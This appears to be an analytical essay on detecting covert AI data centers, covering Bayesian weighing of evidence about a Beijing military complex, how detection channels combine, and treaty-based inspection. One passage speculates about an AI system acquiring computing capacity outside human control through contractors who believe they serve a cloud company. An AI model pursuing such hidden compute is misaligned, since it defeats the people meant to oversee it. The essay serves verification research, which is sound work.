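A large secure site can attract suspicion even if nobody has found computers there. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing could hide a huge data center for developing artificial general intelligence. The article gives the personal opinion of Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

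He points out that the complex covers about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometers), shows signs of underground construction and has a military purpose that would explain heavy security. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He says his non-specialist review found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that the Chinese government would try to conceal it.

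The last point is true but can't support the suspicion, since the same absence of evidence is what an ordinary command center would produce. An observation counts as evidence for a data center only to the extent that it is more likely with one than without:

Odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation with a data center ÷ chance without one)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% chance that the complex contains a large AI data center. Size, secrecy and underground work are nearly as likely at a command center, so together they might multiply the odds by 1.2, raising the chance to only 1.2%. If images showed 100 MW of cooling that no barracks or office could need, and such cooling was 20 times as likely if the complex contained a data center, the chance would rise from 1% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Webster's article identifies a place to watch but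 provides little evidence about what is there.

False alarms can also do damage. An intelligence service that investigates every large military site has less time for each, and if a government makes a false accusation, fewer allies may support its next accusation.

### How several weak methods combine

Suppose outsiders have four independent channels of information: images, electricity and fuel, trade and finance, and people. If each has a chance *p* of exposing the site within three years, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

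Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

If four detection methods each have a 50% chance of noticing the data center, the chance that at least one does is about 94%. At 20% each, it is still about 59%. The advice to combine methods rests on this calculation, which assumes that the methods fail for unrelated reasons.

A secretive government could weaken all four at once if it owns the utility, runs the customs office, buys chips from a friendly supplier and intimidates the workers. A good cover story has the same effect, because every channel then seems to confirm it. Nobody may be looking at the country in the first place. Suppose there is a 30% chance of some such common cause, which reduces every channel to 5%. The chance of detection is then:

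(0.7 × 94%) + (0.3 × 19%) = about 71%

The next table shows what would improve that figure. All the values are assumptions.

| Situation | Each channel normally at 50% | Each channel normally at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent channels | 94% | 59% |
| Four channels, 30% chance that all fall to 5% | 71% | 47% |
| Eight channels, 30% chance that all fall to 5% | 80% | 68% |
| Four channels, 10% chance that all fall to 5% | 86% | 55% |

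If the detection channels are already good, reducing the risk that they all fail for the same reason helps more than doubling their number. A source that the host government can't influence, such as a foreign supplier's records, is then more useful than another kind of satellite. If the channels are weak, adding more of them is the better option.

If the chances build up steadily over the three years, the 71% chance of detection is only about 55% after 18 months, when a quickly built site might start running. If a site exists but nothing has turned up after three years, there is an 85% chance that the common cause is the reason. Finding nothing through any of the four channels is therefore much less reassuring than it looks, because a single cause could explain it.

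### A state, a private front or an AI system

The assumed probabilities depend heavily on who is building. A state can assign land, supply power from its own dam or gas field, leave the project out of its statistics and keep journalists away. It can also close its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this makes aerial photography less effective against the owners most able to hide a large site. But unless the state makes its own AI chips, it needs a foreign supplier, and rival intelligence services may already be watching it.

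A private front company has none of the state's powers, so it has to buy land, sign a power contract or import a power plant, hire builders, and raise $3.8 billion without making a bank suspicious. Each seller learns something about the project. The host government would almost certainly notice such a large customer, but the rest of the world would learn of it only if someone there had a reason to disclose it. Officials might be happy to keep quiet about a company that brings jobs and pays well for electricity.

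An AI system that wanted computing capacity outside human control would be in much the same position as a private front, though this is speculation because no such site is known. The system could do its own engineering and bookkeeping, so fewer people would understand the project. It would still need people to pour concrete and connect transformers, and companies or officials to sign for the land, power and chips, but most of them could believe they were working for an ordinary cloud company. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain involved in building and maintaining data centers even if AI did all the software work.

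If a private front or an AI system without state protection built the data center, it seems more likely than not that at least one foreign government would find out before the site opened, because so many sellers would be involved. If the builder were a state with its own electricity supply and a friendly chip supplier, a major intelligence service would probably still be the first outsider to recognize the site, perhaps around the time it started running. Based on the seven historical cases, the chance of public exposure within three years seems no better than even. None of these judgments is based on measurement, and a single informant could overturn any of them.

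### From noticing to acting

Recognizing the site wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to act. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection, and Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future research. The first obstacle is legal, because a country that has signed no agreement on AI may build whatever data centers it likes. If the chips were smuggled, the exporting country could punish the sellers, but it would have no automatic right to enter the site.

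An international agreement could give governments the right to have a suspected site inspected. Wasil and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can request inspections at short notice. The nuclear test ban treaty would allow inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, but it has not entered into force. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km, so the accusing government would already need to know roughly where to look. Baker and colleagues suggest that members could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so the accuser would not have to prove what was inside.

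A government may also keep what it knows to itself, as the United States did with Fordow for about three years. Publishing the evidence can expose an informant or a satellite's abilities, and an agency that waits may learn more about the owner, though the site keeps running in the meantime.

Each step reduces the chance of a response. If satellites have a 99% chance of detecting the site, and somebody has a 70% chance of recognizing it, a 70% chance of then identifying the owner, and a 40% chance of then acting, the chance of a response is only about 19% (0.99 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4). These values are also invented. A treaty with agreed penalties would mainly raise the chance that somebody acts. MIRI's reply describes penalties that start with sanctions and could go as far as destroying the site, but they would deter a builder only if governments seemed willing to use them.

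Chip smuggling shows that a problem can last long after people know about it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. It also mapped the ownership of a company that the US government was already scrutinizing and that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips, the same amount as Megaspeed.
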